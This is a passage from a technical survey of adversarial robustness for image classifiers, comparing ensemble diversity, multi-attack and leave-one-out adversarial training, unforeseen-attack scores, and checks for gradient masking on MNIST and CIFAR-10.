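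To attack both members, the attacker changes only the 392 pixels where their signs agree. Each change then moves both scores toward the wrong label, and a budget of 0.102 flips both labels. This is only twice the budget needed against one member, even though attacks do not transfer between the two. With five members whose signs are unrelated, the attacker needs a budget of about 0.136.

Gradients that point in opposite directions would cancel when averaged, which could stall the attack at its first step. But a penalty applied at the training images does not control the gradients elsewhere in the box, where they may align even a short distance away.

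Yang and colleagues train each ensemble member on images that look like one class but produce another member's internal features for a different image. Each image is paired with the label a person would give it. The members therefore learn to rely on different fragile features. With three members on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 0.03, only 3% to 6% of successful attacks on one member fooled another. The figure was 60% to 70% for Pang and colleagues' defence, and over 80% between two of the three members for Kariyappa and Qureshi's. However, white-box PGD on the whole ensemble reduced the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' method to 2.2%.

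The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks. For transfer accuracy, an image counts as correct only if the ensemble correctly classifies all 30 attacked versions of it.

| Training | Clean | Transfer from ordinary ensembles, ε = 0.03 | Transfer from ensembles with the same defence, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | Not reported | 1.1% | 0% |
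| Pang and colleagues | 92.8% | 0% | 1.4% | 9.3% | 0% |
| Kariyappa and Qureshi | 88.3% | 39.8% | 13.8% | 9.3% | 0% |
| Yang and colleagues | 91.3% | 51.0% | 23.8% | 37.4% | 2.2% |
| PGD training | 77.2% | 73.2% | Not reported | 69.1% | 48.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, with PGD training | 81.4% | 75.3% | Not reported | 71.4% | 44.1% |

Only the ensembles with PGD training kept much white-box accuracy at 0.03. Adding Yang and colleagues' method to PGD training improved clean and transfer accuracy but lowered this white-box accuracy by four points, perhaps because the ensemble members used some of their capacity for fragile features.

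### Members trained on different attacks

*Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) trains different ensemble members on different attacks and learns how to combine them. It uses nine ResNet-18 networks, called experts. One trains on clean images, four on FGSM with a random budget from 0.01 to 0.09, and four on PGD with a random number of steps from 10 to 50. A small gating network gives each expert a weight that depends on the image, and the output is the weighted sum of the experts' logits. Finally, the experts and the gating network train together on clean, FGSM and PGD images.

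On CIFAR-10, this mixture had 91.2% accuracy on clean images and 64.2% under a white-box PGD attack with 100 steps, three restarts and a budget of 8/255. A single PGD-trained ResNet-18 had 88.0% and 58.1%, respectively. The attacks targeted the whole system, including both the gating network and the experts.

The PGD scores are nevertheless hard to trust. An undefended ResNet-18 kept 37.1% accuracy under the same attack, whereas Yang and colleagues' ordinary ensembles fell to 0% at a similar budget. The PGD-trained network also scored 41.5% under FGSM at 0.03 but 58.1% under PGD at 8/255, or about 0.031, although PGD should do more damage. Both results suggest that the PGD attack was too weak. The cause of any gain is also uncertain, because the mixture has nine times as many ResNet-18 networks as the baseline. Nine experts trained on the same attack would be a better control.

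### Pools of varied MNIST classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, studied variety among undefended MNIST classifiers under a joint white-box attack. They trained three pools of 20 classifiers:

- The low-diversity pool has networks with one hidden layer that differ only in their starting weights.
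- The medium-diversity pool keeps that design but varies the training data and the training settings.
- The high-diversity pool also varies the design, with 16 convolutional networks and 4 with one hidden layer.

The attacker runs PGD on the average loss of all 20 classifiers, sets aside the ones the resulting image fools, and makes a new image to attack the rest. The score is the number of adversarial images needed to fool a chosen share of the classifiers, divided by 20. If the first image fools 12 classifiers and the second fools 5 more, two images have fooled 85% of the classifiers, so the score for that share is 0.1.

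The high-diversity pool scored clearly higher at a budget of 0.05 and kept an advantage at larger budgets. Variety may not be the only reason. The score is 1 when the attacker cannot fool enough classifiers, so a pool of networks that are each harder to fool also scores well. This could matter a lot at 0.05, since Carlini and Wagner needed an average change of 0.14 to fool an undefended convolutional network with I-FGSM.

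A second experiment gives better evidence that shared training matters. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues fine-tuned the high-diversity pool on another 240,000 digits labelled by a single ResNet-18. The number of images needed to fool 85% of the pool fell substantially, while the success rate against individual classifiers barely changed. Developers who want a varied ensemble should therefore avoid training all its members on one model's labels.

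The score does not measure the accuracy of a vote, because one image can make the vote wrong even when it takes several to fool all the classifiers in a pool. In the example above, the first image alone leaves only 8 of 20 classifiers with the right label, which is less than a majority.

### Choosing for the expected attacker

Training on adversarial examples from several source models suits a developer who expects only transfer attacks and lacks the computing power for PGD training. It produces a single network, so it adds no computation when the system is in use, and the developer can compute the frozen models' gradients in advance. A varied ensemble can add further protection, as Kariyappa and Qureshi's combined defence did on MNIST, but every member must process every image. The developer should test either defence against attacks from source models trained with the same defence, since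 an attacker may train one. Keeping the weights secret is not enough if the system returns its scores, because an attacker can estimate gradients from repeated queries.

On MNIST, PGD training takes little enough compute to be the safer choice. Mądry and colleagues' network kept at least 95.4% accuracy under transfer attacks, compared with 93.5% for the best ensemble-trained network under the strongest attack it faced. The two tests used different attacks, but the PGD-trained network also resisted white-box PGD well.

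A defense against an attacker who knows the model should train on examples made by running PGD against the current network, or against the whole ensemble if there is one. Diversity among the ensemble's members is optional. Yang and colleagues' results suggest using it when clean accuracy and resistance to transferred attacks matter more than a few points of white-box accuracy at the full budget.

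## Testing against attacks left out of training

Developers cannot train a network on attacks that have not been invented yet, so researchers leave a known attack out of training and test the network on it. How well the result predicts performance against future attacks depends on how much the omitted attack differs from those used in training. In Kwon and Lee's holdout test, probably only the source model differed.

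### Five ways an attack can be new

The table lists attacks from least to most novel, with an MNIST example of each. The source-model example comes from Mądry and colleagues, and the combination example comes from Tramèr and Boneh. The other three examples use one network, which Ibrahim and colleagues trained only on PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

| What is new | Unseen attack | Accuracy under the training attack | Accuracy under the unseen attack |
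|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | PGD examples computed on a network of another design | 93.2% | 96.4% |
| Method, within the same limit | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| Larger budget | PGD, ℓ∞ 0.4 | 59.2% | 5.1% |
| Perturbation type | PGD, ℓ2 2 | 59.2% | 10.0% |
| Combination of known types | Rotation and shift blended with ℓ∞ changes | 83.8% | 62.6% |

An attack that uses a new source model or a new method still searches the same box of allowed images. A larger budget adds images outside the box, and a new perturbation type changes the shape of the allowed set. A blended attack reaches images outside both of the sets used in training, even though the network was trained on each perturbation type in the blend.

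Attacks that differ more from those used in training do not always do more damage. Raising the ℓ∞ budget to 0.4 hurt Ibrahim and colleagues' network more than switching to ℓ2 did. An attack can also be new in several ways at once. When Park and So left JSMA out of training, testing on it introduced both a new method and a new perturbation type, one that limits the number of changed pixels.

Two attack methods with the same limit on perturbation size can produce very similar perturbations. Ibrahim and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 to identify the attack from the perturbation alone. It told PGD from DeepFool at the same ℓ∞ limit only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training a network on one of these methods and testing it on the other is therefore a fairly mild test.

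### Leaving out one attack at a time

A leave-one-out test measures how well a mixture of attacks prepares a network for one it has not met:

1. Choose the attack families and state what would be new about each one if it were missing.
2. Train a network on all the families but one.
3. Test it on the missing family.
4. Repeat until every family has had its turn as the missing one.
5. For each missing family, also test an undefended network and networks trained on one remaining family each, with as many adversarial examples as the mixture.

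Each attack family needs to be left out in turn because training on one kind of attack often protects against another, but not the reverse. Wang and colleagues found this between ℓp attacks and most visible distortions. Comparing the network trained on the mixture with networks trained on a single family shows whether the mixture protects better than the best single family. Park and So's MNIST experiment left out each of three methods in turn, but did not keep the training sets the same size.

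Networks used to compare training attacks should otherwise be identical. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 1,440 ways of adapting pretrained image classifiers, all trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. The tests included ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and ordinary corruptions such as blur. Although the training attack never changed, results depended on the network's design, its earlier training and the loss function. A mixture of attacks tested on a better network could therefore seem to benefit from variety when the improvement came from the network.

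### A missing attack on deepfake detectors

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* includes a leave-one-out test with training sets of equal size. The researchers trained five detectors from scratch on FaceForensics++, a collection of genuine and faked face videos. Adversarial images made up 20% of every training set, split equally among the attacks used.

The attacks were FGSM, four-step PGD and FPBA, which also alters the image's frequency content. All three had an ℓ∞ budget of 9/255, so the attack left out of training differed from the others in method but not in perturbation limit. The success rate counts every attacked image that a detector mislabels, including any it would have mislabelled without the attack.

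When the source model had the same design as the target, the three attacks succeeded 85.7% of the time on average against undefended detectors. Training on all three cut this to 1.1%. But the test images came from undefended detectors, so an attacker with the defended detector's weights would probably do better.

When one attack was left out of training, that attack's success rate was between 29.7% and 35.7%. The table compares these figures with the undefended rate for the same attack and with the rate under single-attack training, averaged over the five detectors.

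| Missing attack | Undefended | Trained on the other two | Trained on one of the other two | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 29.7% | FGSM 50.6%, FPBA 52.3% | 0.1% |
| FGSM | 71.7% | 29.7% | PGD 31.1%, FPBA 32.1% | 1.6% |
| FPBA | 85.8% | 35.7% | PGD 29.5%, FGSM 43.4% | 1.8% |

Training on the other two attacks prevented more than half of the omitted attack's successes in every case. PGD and FGSM both ended with a 29.7% success rate, but PGD started much higher, so the defence lowered its rate by 70 percentage points and FGSM's by 42.

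Variety explains only part of this protection. When PGD was left out of training, a mixture of FGSM and FPBA beat the better single attack by 21 points. When FGSM was left out, mixing the other two attacks gave an advantage of 1.4 points, which could be chance because the paper reports no repeated training runs. When FPBA was left out, a mixture of PGD and FGSM did 6 points worse than PGD alone. Replacing half of the PGD examples with FGSM ones apparently weakened the defence, which fits Khamaiseh and colleagues' finding that adding FGSM lowered robustness.

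The next table shows success rates for the attack left out of training in harder conditions, first against undefended detectors and then against detectors trained on the other two attacks. The new dataset is Celeb-DF-V2, whose fakes were made with a different face-swapping method.

| Missing attack | Same dataset, other source design | New dataset, same source design | New dataset, other source design |
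|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.8% → 39.5% | 65.1% → 68.1% | 66.7% → 72.9% |
| FGSM | 56.5% → 38.9% | 48.4% → 55.5% | 49.2% → 56.5% |
| FPBA | 59.9% → 39.9% | 45.5% → 64.1% | 51.5% → 66.2% |

The defence still helped when only the source design changed, but on the new dataset all six results were 3 to 19 percentage points worse than with no defence. Leaving an attack out of training can't be the whole cause, because training on all three attacks also raised the average attack success rate on that dataset, from 53.0% to 59.1% with the same source design. Training on FPBA alone lowered the rate from 53.0% to 47.5%.

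The researchers suspect that the detectors overfitted to the traces that attacks leave in the training data. Ordinary errors may also contribute, since the success rate includes them. The detectors had not become worse at ranking clean fakes above clean genuine images, but that ranking does not measure how many errors they make at a fixed cut-off.

### 70,000 held-out digits

Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, tested diversity-based adversarial training on MNIST. To make many adversarial versions of each digit, they devised the hot/cold method. It picks a wrong label, finds the direction in pixel space that raises that label's score and lowers the correct label's score, and moves the image in that direction until the classifier's label changes. Repeating this for each wrong label gives up to nine versions of one digit.

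They trained the small LeNet network on different selections of these images. The test set had 70,000 other adversarial digits computed using several networks, with 5,000 for each of 14 types.

| Images added in training | Number | Error on held-out adversarial digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.2% |
| Small random distortions | 1,000,000 | 48.4% |
| FGSM | Not stated | 31.1% |
| Gradient without taking signs | 37,663 | 29.6% |
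| Hot/cold, five most likely wrong labels | Not stated | 21.5% |
| Hot/cold, all nine wrong labels | About 340,000 | 21.1% |
| Hot/cold, all nine, with changes 5% larger | About 340,000 | 14.9% |

The hot/cold networks did best, but nine of the 14 test types were hot/cold attacks, one for each wrong label. A network trained on all nine had therefore been trained on most of the test types, while the FGSM network had been trained on only one. The training sets also differed greatly in size, although a million randomly distorted digits helped far less than 37,663 adversarial ones.

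Adding the four least likely wrong labels lowered the error by only 0.4 points, even though the smaller set left out four of the test types. Making the changes 5% larger lowered it by 6.3 points with about the same number of images, so the size of the changes mattered more than the last four target labels. Images changed just enough to reach one network's boundary may do little to train another network, while slightly larger changes push that network's boundary further out.

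### Equal losses and stronger attacks

Ibrahim and colleagues went further and tested MNIST networks on attack methods and perturbation budgets that were not used to train any of them. The table compares PGD training with training on a mixture of clean, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images. The last column adds their penalty for uneven losses.

| Test | What is new for the mixture | PGD only | Mixture, plain average | Mixture with penalty |
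|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | Nothing | 84.4% | 99.0% | 90.0% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Nothing | 59.2% | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Method | 55.0% | 42.3% | 58.8% |
| DeepFool, ℓ∞ 0.4 | Budget, up from 0.11 | 19.4% | 7.1% | 64.8% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ 0.4 | Budget, up from 0.3 | 5.1% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2 | Method, since Carlini-Wagner is an ℓ2 attack | 10.0% | 53.6% | 44.0% |

The plain mixture was more accurate than PGD training under the PGD attack used to train both, but 13 points less accurate under AutoAttack. Training on more attacks therefore made the network weaker against an unseen attack with the same perturbation limit. Adding the penalty reversed this result, but lowered clean accuracy by 9 points and accuracy under ℓ2 PGD by almost 10.

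PGD at a budget of 0.4 cut the network's accuracy to 4.0%, so the 64.8% accuracy under DeepFool at the same budget does not show robustness. DeepFool missed most of the available adversarial examples. Ibrahim and colleagues report a union accuracy of 25.9%, but they exclude PGD at 0.4 on the grounds that every network failed against it. Including that attack would lower the union accuracy to 4.0% or less.

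Results were similar on CIFAR-10 for perturbation types that were absent from every network's training. PGD training gave 50.5% accuracy against colour shifts and 12.1% against image warping. The plain mixture gave 24.5% and 4.0%, and the mixture with the penalty gave 63.5% and 31.8%. The way training combined the attacks therefore mattered at least as much as the number of attacks.

### Refusing to label suspicious images

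Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) suggest in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* that ordinary adversarial training generalises poorly because it teaches the network to give confident answers everywhere in the training box. The network cannot sensibly extend this confidence outside the box, where other digits may lie. They instead train it to become less certain as the change to an image grows, so that it can reject images rather than mislabel them.

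For half of each batch, they search for the change δ that gives the highest probability to any wrong label. The target for that image is a mixture of the correct answer and a uniform guess over the $K$ classes:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda \cdot \text{correct label} + (1-\lambda)\cdot\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \Big(1 - \min\big(1, \tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{10}.$$

With a budget of 0.3, a change of 0.03 gives λ = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so the target probability is about 0.41 for the correct digit and 0.065 for each of the others. At a change of 0.15, the target probability is about 0.1 for every digit. The other half of the batch is clean images with ordinary labels.

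Every network could reject images that fell below a confidence threshold, set after training to reject at most 1% of correctly labelled clean images. The table gives the error rate among images that the attacker can get past this threshold. The MSD network comes from Maini and colleagues and was trained on three perturbation types.

| Attack on MNIST | PGD training, half clean | MSD | Confidence-calibrated training |
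|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.7% | 34.3% | 7.4% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4 | 100% | 98.9% | 11.9% |
| ℓ2 3 | 81.5% | 59.2% | 0.3% |
| ℓ1 18 | 24.6% | 55.9% | 1.8% |
| ℓ0, 15 pixels | 23.9% | 66.4% | 14.8% |
| Any change to a two-pixel border | 73.7% | 8.8% | 0.2% |

The PGD-trained network failed completely when the ℓ∞ budget rose from 0.3 to 0.4. The calibrated network, which also trained only on ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, resisted the larger budget and every new perturbation type much better. It did somewhat worse than the PGD-trained network under the attack used in training.

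These error rates don't count rejected images as errors, so subtracting them from 100% does not give robust accuracy. Rejection is useful if a person can check the image, but an attacker who only wants to stop a system from reading digits still succeeds. The result for larger budgets did not hold on CIFAR-10, where doubling the budget to 0.06 raised the calibrated network's error to 92.4%.

Neither MSD nor PGD training included the 15-pixel attack or the border attack. The MSD network had a much lower error than the PGD network on the border attack but a much higher one on the 15-pixel attack. The networks had different designs, so the cause is uncertain, but training on three types of attack did not protect the MSD network against every new one.

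### Training across budgets

An attacker with a smaller budget can't produce any new images, since every change within 0.2 is also within 0.3. But a network trained at one budget may still handle small changes less well than one trained for them. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, measured this on colour photographs and tried to build one network for all budgets.

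Their network takes the budget as a second input. A small added network turns ε into a scale $\Gamma(\epsilon)$ and a shift $B(\epsilon)$ for each channel, which is one of the feature maps inside the main network. Features $h$ become

$$(1+\Gamma(\epsilon))\cdot h + B(\epsilon).$$

During training, a perturbation budget is drawn at random for each attack, and the network is given that value. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. The average covers clean images and budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

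| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 1/255 | 93.1% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% | 65.6% |
| Fixed budget of 8/255 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% | 69.8% |
| Random budgets, ordinary network | 87.6% | 78.6% | 67.0% | 39.2% | 71.2% |
| Budget as input, set to the true value | 93.9% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% | 74.7% |
| Budget as input, always set to 8/255 | 87.4% | 79.6% | 69.8% | 45.2% | 73.1% |

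Random budgets alone raised average accuracy by 1.4 points but lowered accuracy at the largest budget by almost 4 points. Giving the network the budget as an input avoided that loss. A defender rarely knows the attacker's budget, so the version with the input always set to 8/255 is more realistic, and it still beat fixed training at 8/255 in every column. A wrong setting can greatly reduce accuracy, which fell to 11.7% under attacks of 8/255 when the input was set to zero.

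Hou and Liu also tested budgets missing from training. At 5, 6 and 7/255, with the input set to 8/255, their network kept 64.0%, 57.6% and 51.4% accuracy, about 3 to 4 points more than fixed training at 8/255. All of these budgets lie between values used in training, so the results do not show what happens when the attacker exceeds the largest training budget, as in the MNIST failures at 0.4.

### A score for unforeseen attacks

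Accuracy under different unseen attacks is hard to compare, because 40% may be excellent against one attack and poor against another. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, therefore divide a network's accuracy by what a defender could achieve with advance knowledge of the attack. For an attack $A$ at six sizes $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_6$, the score is

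$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{accuracy of the tested network at } \varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{best accuracy after training on } A \text{ at } \varepsilon_k}.$$

If a network's six accuracies add up to 280% and those of the specially trained networks add up to 400%, the score is 70. A score near 100 means the network does about as well as a defence built for that attack. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of the work, warns that testing too narrow a range of attack sizes can reverse the conclusion, so the score covers six sizes.

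Kang and colleagues averaged the score over six attacks that they kept out of training: ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, changes to JPEG-compressed data, fog, snow and a patterned noise called Gabor noise. On 100 classes from ImageNet, an undefended network averaged 14.0. Training on ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 raised this to 42.3, but training at 32/255 gave only 31.8. The score against ℓ∞ attacks was 72.1 after training at 4/255 and 88.1 after training at 32/255. A developer who tested only the training attack would therefore have chosen the network that was worse, on average, against the other six.

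The same method would work on MNIST, where training a reference network for each attack takes little computing. The attack sizes would need to be recalibrated, because a change that leaves a photograph recognisable may erase a digit.

### Does variety beat the best single attack?

Kang and colleagues also trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes together, using whichever had the higher loss for each image. The best of these networks averaged 50.9 on the six unseen attacks, compared with 50.7 for the best network trained on ℓ2 alone, but joint training took twice as much computation. The best network trained on ℓ∞ alone averaged 42.3, so switching from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 would give nearly all the gain of joint training. AugMix, which adds variety without adversarial training by mixing ordinary random distortions of each image, raised an undefended network's score from 13.2 to 23.2.

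A mixture can fall behind its best ingredient because learning to resist one attack may undo resistance to another. Wang and colleagues derive an approximate limit on how far training on one attack can move the weights without raising the average loss over that attack and a second one:

$$\|\Delta\theta\| < \frac{2\,\|\nabla R_{\text{avg}}\|\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}.$$

Here $\nabla R_{\text{avg}}$ is the gradient of the average loss, ψ is the angle between it and the gradient for the attack in training, and $\lambda_{\max}$ measures how sharply the average loss curves. With a gradient of length 0.5 and a curvature of 10, the weights can safely move 0.08 if cos ψ is 0.8, but only 0.02 if cos ψ is 0.2. This effect is more of a risk for a left-out attack than for one in the mixture, because no later training step corrects the damage.

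Training on several attacks clearly helps when the attacker uses one of them, as the fall from 85.7% to 1.1% on the deepfake detectors shows. It also protects a developer who would otherwise have picked a poor single attack. But these experiments do not show that it reliably beats training on the best single attack when the test attack is new. It clearly did so when PGD was left out of the detectors' training, and on MNIST only when Ibrahim and colleagues also penalised uneven losses.

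The MNIST evidence cannot settle whether training on a mixture of attacks improves robustness to attacks left out of training. Park and So gave their mixtures more examples, Rozsa and colleagues' test set overlapped with their training attacks, and Ibrahim and colleagues included clean images in their mixture but not in their PGD training. A leave-one-out test that used equal numbers of examples and recomputed them for every batch would remove these problems.

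## Checking that measured robustness is real

Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper limit on a network's true robust accuracy, and a public MNIST challenge shows how far the measured value can fall for one fixed network. In June 2017, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited researchers to attack a network trained with their PGD recipe, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. They kept the weights secret until October, then opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks and accepted entries until May 2022.

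| White-box attack | Date | Accuracy | Errors on 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | November 2017 | 96.36% | 364 |
| PGD, 100 steps | November 2017 | 92.52% | 748 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 random restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% | 1,038 |
| Gradient attack aimed at the best wrong label for each image | May 2018 | 88.85% | 1,115 |
| Square Attack, which is gradient-free | January 2020 | 88.25% | 1,175 |
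| Guided Local Attack, the best entry | August 2021 | 88.00% | 1,200 |

Testing with FGSM alone would have missed 70% of the errors that the best entry produced. Restarting PGD added 290 errors, but the following four years of competition added only 162 more, so the true robust accuracy is probably not far below 88%. It could still be somewhat lower if an image counts as an error whenever any of the entries fools the model on it.

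### How a threshold hides the gradient

The scores for this network are much less reliable for other perturbation types, because the thresholds in its first layer cause gradient masking. A simplified threshold unit, with one pixel value $x$ as its input, computes

$$u(x) = \max(0,\; 5x - 1.5).$$

The output is zero for pixel values up to 0.3 and then rises by 0.5 for each further 0.1. At a black pixel, both the output and its slope are zero. For an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the zero slope is accurate, since no allowed change to that pixel affects the output.

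The zero slope is misleading when an attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 2. Suppose the correct label leads by 2, and each unit of output from a threshold unit reduces the lead by 0.2. Raising 20 black pixels to 0.44 makes each pixel's unit output 0.7. This reduces the lead by 20 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 2.8 and changes the predicted label. The change has an ℓ2 norm of 0.44 × √20 ≈ 1.97, which is within the budget. Its ℓ1 norm of 8.8 is also within the ℓ1 budget of 10 that MNIST studies often use.

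PGD misses this change because the gradient for all 20 pixels is zero, so PGD leaves them black. A random start doesn't help, because spreading an ℓ2 length of 2 over 784 pixels moves each one by only about 0.07, far short of the threshold. The same problem weakened the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks that Tramèr and Boneh used when training on several perturbation types.

Schott and colleagues measured the effect on the released challenge network. The table shows accuracy under attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5.

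| Attack | Undefended network | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 18% | 91% |
| Iterative gradient attack | 13% | 88% |
| The same attack, with the gradient estimated from outputs | 37% | 88% |
| Pointwise Attack | 91% | 71% |
| Boundary Attack | 21% | 37% |
| All ℓ2 attacks combined | 8% | 35% |

The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network already mislabels and moves it towards the original while the label stays wrong. It approaches the threshold from above, so the flat region around the original image cannot stall it. The third row shows that avoiding the network's own gradients is not enough. The attack in that row estimates the slope by changing pixels slightly and comparing the outputs, and near a black pixel the true slope is zero.

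Mądry and colleagues estimated that the median ℓ2 change needed to fool their adversarially trained network was above 5. The Boundary Attack lowered the estimate to 1.4, compared with 1.1 for an undefended network. In ℓ0, which counts changed pixels, their network was less robust than the undefended one. Changing 4 pixels fooled it on half the images, compared with 9 for the undefended network.

### Rounding pixels and redrawing digits

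Schott and colleagues compared the PGD-trained network with an ordinary convolutional network that rounds every pixel to black or white. The median ℓ∞ change needed to fool the network was 0.34 for both. But when changes were limited to 0.3, the limit used in adversarial training, the rounding network kept 64% accuracy, compared with 88% for the PGD-trained one. Grey pixels at the edges of strokes probably explain part of the gap, because a change of 0.3 can push any pixel between 0.2 and 0.8 across the rounding threshold.

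In Schott and colleagues' own classifier, called analysis by synthesis, the model for each digit $c$ turns a short code $z$ into a drawing $G_c(z)$ of that digit. To label an image $x$, the classifier searches for the code that gives each digit its best score,

$$\ell_c(x) = \max_z\Big[-\text{penalty}(z) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G_c(z)-x\|_2^2\Big],$$

and chooses the digit with the highest score. The penalty is larger for codes that are unusual in the training data, and σ sets how much a mismatch between drawing and image counts.

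This design limits what an ℓ2 attacker can do. Suppose the penalties are equal, the best drawing of a 3 is at a distance of 4 from the image, and the best drawing of an 8 is at a distance of 6. An ℓ2 change of size ε can increase the distance to the first drawing by at most ε and reduce the distance to any drawing of an 8 by at most ε, so the attacker needs a change of at least 1 to flip the label. Using such a bound, Schott and colleagues guaranteed that flipping the label takes an ℓ2 change of at least 0.69 on average across the test images. Their attacks needed a median change of 2.3, and the classifier kept 80% accuracy when changes were limited to 1.5.

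The analysis-by-synthesis classifier was also better at recognising when an image contained no digit. Schott and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it to make each model at least 90% confident in a chosen label. The PGD-trained network gave confident labels to unrecognisable images, but the analysis-by-synthesis classifier did not.

Neither version of the model resists every perturbation type. The basic version kept only 8% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Adding rounding raised this to 77% but lowered accuracy under ℓ2 attacks to 39%. The attack results may also overstate the model's robustness, because ordinary gradients cannot pass through the search for the best code. Schott and colleagues acknowledged this and designed an attack that moves the image towards the best drawing of a wrong digit, but a stronger attack may exist. Classification is slow because the model tries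 8,000 random codes for every digit before refining the best one. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was only 54%.

### Six checks

A tester can detect most gradient masking by comparing attacks that should lower accuracy by different amounts. These comparisons apply separately to each perturbation type, because a network can pass them for ℓ∞ and fail for ℓ2.

1. Run white-box PGD with at least 100 steps and many restarts. Accuracy should be lower than under FGSM, and it should settle as the number of steps and restarts grows. If FGSM does more damage, as it did to Khamaiseh and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the gradients are probably misleading.
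2. Run a gradient-free attack that can make large changes, such as the Boundary Attack or Square Attack. It has less information than PGD, so a clearly lower accuracy is a warning sign. On the challenge network the gap was 1.4 points under ℓ∞ attacks, which is a mild sign at most, but 51 points under ℓ2 attacks.
3. Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. If accuracy levels off well above zero, the attack is probably failing, because a large enough budget lets the attacker replace the image entirely.
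4. Try adversarial examples from several other models. If they do more damage than the white-box attack, the white-box attack is too weak. On the challenge network the order was as it should be, with 92.76% accuracy under the best transfer attack and 88.00% under the best white-box attack.
5. Run a standard suite such as AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, a minimum-distance attack and Square Attack. A result well below the developer's own test means that the developer's attacks were too weak or badly tuned.
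6. Design an attack for the particular defence. If it lowers accuracy far below the standard suite's result, the defence was blocking the standard attacks without removing the adversarial examples.

The result of the fourth check can depend on the choice of source models. PGD examples computed on one adversarially trained copy of the challenge network left the network's accuracy at 97.79%, but examples computed on three such copies together lowered it to 93.54%. The best transfer attack also lowered accuracy further than any in Mądry and colleagues' paper, where accuracy under transfer attacks never fell below 95.4%.

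The third check has an exception. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) retrained the MNIST network with PGD at budgets of 0.4 and above. In nearly every run, its accuracy was 11.35% both on clean images and under attack. MNIST has 1,135 ones among its 10,000 test images, so these networks had almost certainly learned to answer "1" for every image, and no attack can lower the accuracy of a classifier that does this.

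Sharma and Chen also attacked the original network without the limit of 0.3 per pixel, using examples computed on three undefended networks. An attack that keeps the ℓ1 change small fooled the original network on 94.5% of images, with an average ℓ2 change of 4.2. PGD fooled it on 99.9%, but with a limit of 0.8 per pixel and an average ℓ2 change of 13.3. The median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with another label is below 9, so many of the PGD images may no longer show the original digit. Very large limits are therefore useful for checking that an attack works, but not for measuring robustness.

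### Adapting the attack

Rounding has zero slope almost everywhere, so the rounding network gives ordinary gradient attacks no useful information. Schott and colleagues adapted the attack by keeping the rounding when they computed the network's output but ignoring it when they computed the gradient, as if each pixel had passed through unchanged. An iterative attack using this gradient lowered accuracy to 70% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, compared with 85% under transfer attacks. They then shrank each successful change by moving altered pixels only as far as the rounding threshold of 0.5, since moving them further has no effect.

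A tester could treat the learned thresholds the same way, by replacing each threshold unit with a sloped one when computing the gradient. Other defences need different adaptations, as the attacks designed for Pang and colleagues' ensembles showed. A developer therefore cannot rely on the fifth check alone, although it catches many mistakes. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) summarises AutoAttack's original results on 49 published defences. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the developers had reported for all but one defence. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 defences and more than 30 points for eight.

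### Combining minimum-distance attacks

AutoAttack measures accuracy at one budget at a time, but the best defence at one budget may not be the best at another. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the PGD-trained MNIST network beat the rounded version of analysis by synthesis by 11 points. Schott and colleagues report that a budget of 0.35 would have strongly favoured the rounded version.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) combines attacks that search for the smallest successful change, so no budget has to be chosen. For each image, it keeps the smallest change that any attack finds. If three attacks fool the network with ℓ∞ changes of 0.41, 0.34 and 0.29, the image counts as correct at budgets below 0.29 and as an error from 0.29 up. Repeating this for every image gives a full curve of accuracy against budget.

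Running every attack at full length would take too much computation, so a greedy search selects a smaller set in advance. The search starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds either a new attack or extra steps for one already chosen, whichever gives the largest improvement per query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network.

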